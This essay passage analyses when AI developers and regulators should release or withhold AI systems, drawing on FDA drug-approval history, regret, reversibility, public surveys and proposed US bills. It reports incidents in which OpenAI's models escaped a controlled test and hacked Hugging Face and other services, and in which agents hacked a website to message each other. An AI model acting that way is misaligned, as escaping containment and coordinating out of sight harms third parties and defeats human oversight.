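The regulator would block a system with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and the company would release one with a 10% chance. Their thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 300 even if they agreed about the risk.

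However, harm isn't always visible. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept it quiet. Smaller harms can be even harder to trace, since someone who falls for a fraudulent email can rarely tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

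### Blame in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades risked two similar errors, approving a harmful drug and keeping a good one from patients. Alexander Schmidt, who led the agency in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held more hearings to criticise its approvals than anyone could count. In remarks quoted by Econlib, he said that approving a controversial new drug would probably lead to an investigation of the agency and the individuals involved.

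*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the agency, argues that this incentive exists because nobody can identify the victims of a missing drug, though it treats AIDS patients as an exception. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, likewise conclude that the FDA overemphasizes errors of commission and that its desire to avoid blame makes this worse. They treat the bias and the fear of blame as separate causes, so removing one might leave the other in place.

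In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one. They then looked for the standard of evidence that would minimise the total harm. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which had no good treatment, they found that the best standard would raise that chance to 27.9%.

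These percentages aren't decision thresholds, but a simple model can convert them. Assume that half of the drugs in trials work, that the data are normally distributed, and that a trial with the 2.5% standard detects 80% of the drugs that work:

| | 2.5% standard | 27.9% standard |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved, out of 100 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| Good drugs missed, out of 100 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Probability that the drug works needed for approval | 83% | 9% |

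The 83% threshold makes sense only if approving a useless drug is almost five times as bad as missing a good one, while the 9% threshold makes sense only if missing a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

The same study found that the 2.5% standard was too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. A regulator who wanted only to avoid blame for approvals would be too strict in both cases. The results could instead come from using one convention for every disease, so they measure how far the standard is from the best one but don't show that blame is the reason.

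The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease they treated got more media coverage and when the richest group representing its patients had more money. Changes in which party controlled Congress or the presidency seemed to make no difference. This suggests that regulators also face political pressure over delay once someone draws attention to it.

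A faster review isn't necessarily more lenient, though. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, notes that every study it found from before 2014 used review speed as its main outcome, and warns that findings about speed may not apply to approval decisions.

At the FDA's public hearings, a drug's benefits may be more visible than its harms. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) asks whether people with bad experiences are going unheard if 99% of the patients and relatives who speak support approval. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that some critics blame the agency for unsafe drugs and others for slow approvals.

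Blame also tends to follow outcomes, which can make it unfair. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes an argument by Carpenter and Michael Ting that withdrawing a drug doesn't prove that approving it was an error, since trials may have had no way to detect the harm. Under an expected-regret rule, approving such a drug was likewise the right decision if it had lower expected regret than rejecting it at the time, even though the regret in hindsight is large.

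### Pressures on AI companies

An AI company earns revenue from a release, and outsiders may suffer much of the harm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. These companies had no part in deciding whether the test was safe enough to run.

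OpenAI's models did this during a test, so withholding a system from the public doesn't remove all of the danger. If a fifth of the harm could happen inside the developer's laboratory, withholding would prevent only 800 of the 1,000, and the danger threshold would rise from 0.99% to 1.2%. Preventing the rest requires safer testing or not training the system.

Competition can raise the threshold even for a company that cares about outsiders. If it counts the full harm of 1,000 but only its own lost profit of 2, it should withhold a system when the chance of danger is above 0.2%. But if a rival is 90% likely to cause the same harm anyway, withholding prevents an average loss of only 100. The company still loses 2, so its threshold rises to about 2%. Every company can reason this way, so all of them may release systems that each would have withheld without rivals.

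Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. The argument is valid if the others would continue. But a company has a financial reason to overestimate the chance that rivals will continue, and its own decision to continue makes them more likely to do so.

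Developers can still make money in several ways after releasing a model's weights, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, can sell subscriptions and hosted access to a model whose weights are public.

### Two decisions to hold back

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could be used to attack other people's software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release, but gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon Web Services, so that members could repair their code first.

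This reduced both losses, because most attackers couldn't use the model and defenders still got some of its benefits. The public had to wait less than three months for a similar model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking and questions on sensitive areas of biology. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

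Anthropic judged in April that no existing safeguards were good enough. By June it had new ones, which lowered q for a public release, so the quick reversal doesn't show that the restriction was a mistake. How much benefit the restriction prevented depends on what ordinary users would have done with the model during those months, and nobody can observe that.

OpenAI's decision in August 2026 concerned training as well as release. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research, the company said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities, and that monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of those risks. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so the pause probably cost little immediate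 revenue.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If others reached the same capabilities, a long pause by one company would be less useful, but everyone would have more reason to strengthen their defences.

OpenAI paused development of Astra, an unreleased model, after the Hugging Face attack. The pause followed a bad outcome, as in the experiments on football coaches, but it can be explained without regret. OpenAI had rated Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and Fortune reports that the company's own policy committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI said that Astra had no part in the attack and that the company's new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to it. A rule written in advance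 can be useful because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels after an accident.

### Regret without survivors

Drug regulators and software companies survive their mistakes and can regret them, but if an AI system kills everyone, nobody will be left to regret releasing it. A decision-maker who tries to minimise the regret that people will actually feel therefore has to count the regret from extinction as zero.

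To see how much this matters, divide the loss of 1,000 from a dangerous system into two possible outcomes:

| If the system is dangerous | Probability | Loss | Regret that people later feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster with survivors | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Extinction | 10% | 9,100 | 0 |
| Average | | 1,000 | 90 |

Counting the whole loss gives the usual threshold of 0.99%, while counting only the regret that people later feel raises it to 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%.

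Under the second threshold, the developer would also become more willing to release a system as it became more likely to kill everyone. If the chance that a dangerous system causes extinction rises to one half, the average loss rises to 4,600 and the correct threshold falls to 0.2%. But average felt regret falls from 90 to 50, because fewer outcomes leave anyone alive to feel it, so the threshold based on felt regret rises to 16.7%.

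A developer might rate her regret over causing extinction at 100 out of 100, even though she would be dead and unable to feel it. Her rating could express how bad she thinks extinction would be, or how distressed she is now at the thought of causing it. Only the first measures the loss, and the scale limits how large a loss she can report.

People might survive a lasting loss of control over AI, but their regret could be a poor measure of what they had lost. Those who made the decision would die within a few decades, and their descendants might never have known a world that humans controlled. If AI systems also influenced what people knew and wanted, people might not regret the change at all.

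Regret defined as a loss avoids these problems because no one has to be alive to feel it. But someone must decide in advance which losses count, and including future generations made a very large difference in Bostrom's example.

### Which mistakes can be undone

A developer who withholds a system can usually release it later, as Anthropic did with a Mythos-level model. Whether she can undo a release depends on how she released the system. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This was possible because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled.

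Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI evaluated the model for the British and American governments in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Once the weights are published, as Forkast notes, users can quickly remove the safeguards and run copies on machines with no outside connection. If testers later discover a dangerous ability, Moonshot cannot recall those copies.

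Critics of the FDA make the opposite point about drugs. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes wrongly approving a drug as a self-correcting error, unlike wrongly rejecting one. Patients who take a harmful drug generate evidence against it, but a rejected drug generates no such evidence because nobody takes it. This applies fairly well to a hosted AI system whose failures are small and visible. It doesn't apply to published weights, and extinction leaves no chance to correct anything. Developers can also keep testing a system they withhold, so wrongly withholding it can be self-correcting too.

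The ability to wait is valuable only if waiting teaches the developer something or makes the system safer. Let L be the part of the benefit that a delay destroys permanently, and assume that the delay reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous. The developer should wait if q is above:

L / (L + C)

If a later release recovers nine tenths of the benefit, L is 1, and she should wait whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%. If a later release recovers nothing, L is 10, and the threshold is the usual 0.99%. If she learns nothing during the delay, she faces the same choice afterwards and has lost 1.

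Deaths that the system would have prevented always belong in L, because a later release cannot bring those people back. Damage from attacks that the system would have helped defenders stop also belongs in L. Sales lost to a rival may be gone for good for the company, but the loss to society is much smaller because the rival's customers get a similar product. A company that calls a delay irreversible may therefore be describing only the harm to its own market position.

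Delaying a release postpones its benefits, and it can also be dangerous if it lets a less careful rival take a permanent lead. Wrongly releasing and wrongly delaying are then both irreversible, and an appeal to caution doesn't settle which is worse. The developer has to estimate how likely the rival is to succeed and how much more dangerous its system would be.

### How the public weighs the errors

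Opinion surveys suggest that most people worry more about AI developing too fast than too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. In the same poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, but only about half rated promoting innovation as highly important.

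People don't have to give anything up to answer these questions. Someone may also want slower development to protect jobs, which has little to do with whether a particular system is dangerous.

Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians that did include trade-offs. Of these, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. For someone who cares only about delay and the risk of catastrophe, that is worthwhile if a catastrophe is at least as bad as about 222 years of delay (10 / 0.045). A majority also supported delays of 50 years. If the reduction in risk were the same, that would raise the figure to about 1,100 years.

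Half of the respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Their danger threshold is therefore below 1%, whereas Bostrom's assumptions gave 33% for 20 extra years of life.

Overlooking lost benefits can't fully explain these answers, because the question stated the benefits. A preference for doing nothing can't either, since a 10-year delay would require governments to act. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% worried more that it would regulate AI too much.

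The survey is better evidence that many people put a very high value on avoiding catastrophe than that they would refuse every system above an exact risk threshold. People may not distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk in a hypothetical question, and may not believe that AI would deliver the promised benefits.

In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology survey of national security experts, a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This majority may include people who would be content to continue, because it counts those whose estimate exactly equals their tolerance.

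### Approval before release

Several bills in the US Congress would give the government more responsibility for both errors. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for the government, instead of AI companies, to set binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

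Schiff had discussed both errors in a September essay. He wrote that AI offers great opportunities for scientific progress, but he mainly warned against inaction. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

At present, a company doesn't need permission to release an AI system, so it is the obvious party to blame if the system is dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would have approved the release and independent organisations would have tested the system, so they would share the blame with the company. If the government refused to approve a safe system, it would also be responsible for the lost benefits, though users who never had the system might not notice the loss.

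A law that requires approval also makes release, rather than blocking, count as the action. The earlier regulator, who regrets harm from acting twice as much as harm from not acting, would then lower her threshold from 2% to 0.5%. She would be four times as strict, with the same estimates of the danger and the benefits.

Drug regulation suggests such a regulator would be too cautious, but the comparison isn't exact. An AI company knows what a refusal costs it and has money to publicise its case. Carpenter's findings on wealthy patient groups suggest this could speed up reviews. The regulator might then hear a lot about the company's lost profits, but much less about outsiders who would bear the harm or users who would gain from a small developer's system.

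Approval could also make companies less careful if it protects them from blame. In the first example, the company counted 1% of the harm and had a threshold of 16.7%. If approval halved that share, its threshold would rise to 28.6%, and safety would depend more on the regulator.

The SAFE AI Act, another of the bills, would counter this by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability works only up to the company's ability to pay. A company with assets of 50 can lose at most 50 in a disaster that costs 1,000. If it stands to make a profit of 2, its threshold would be 3.8%, compared with 0.2% if it could pay in full. No one could enforce liability after human extinction.

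A clear legal standard could help the regulator resist pressure from either side. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to the danger threshold because it requires estimates of both M and C. If the regulator also had to publish both estimates with each refusal, researchers could check them when a similar system came out elsewhere, and it would be easier to see what was lost by withholding a system.
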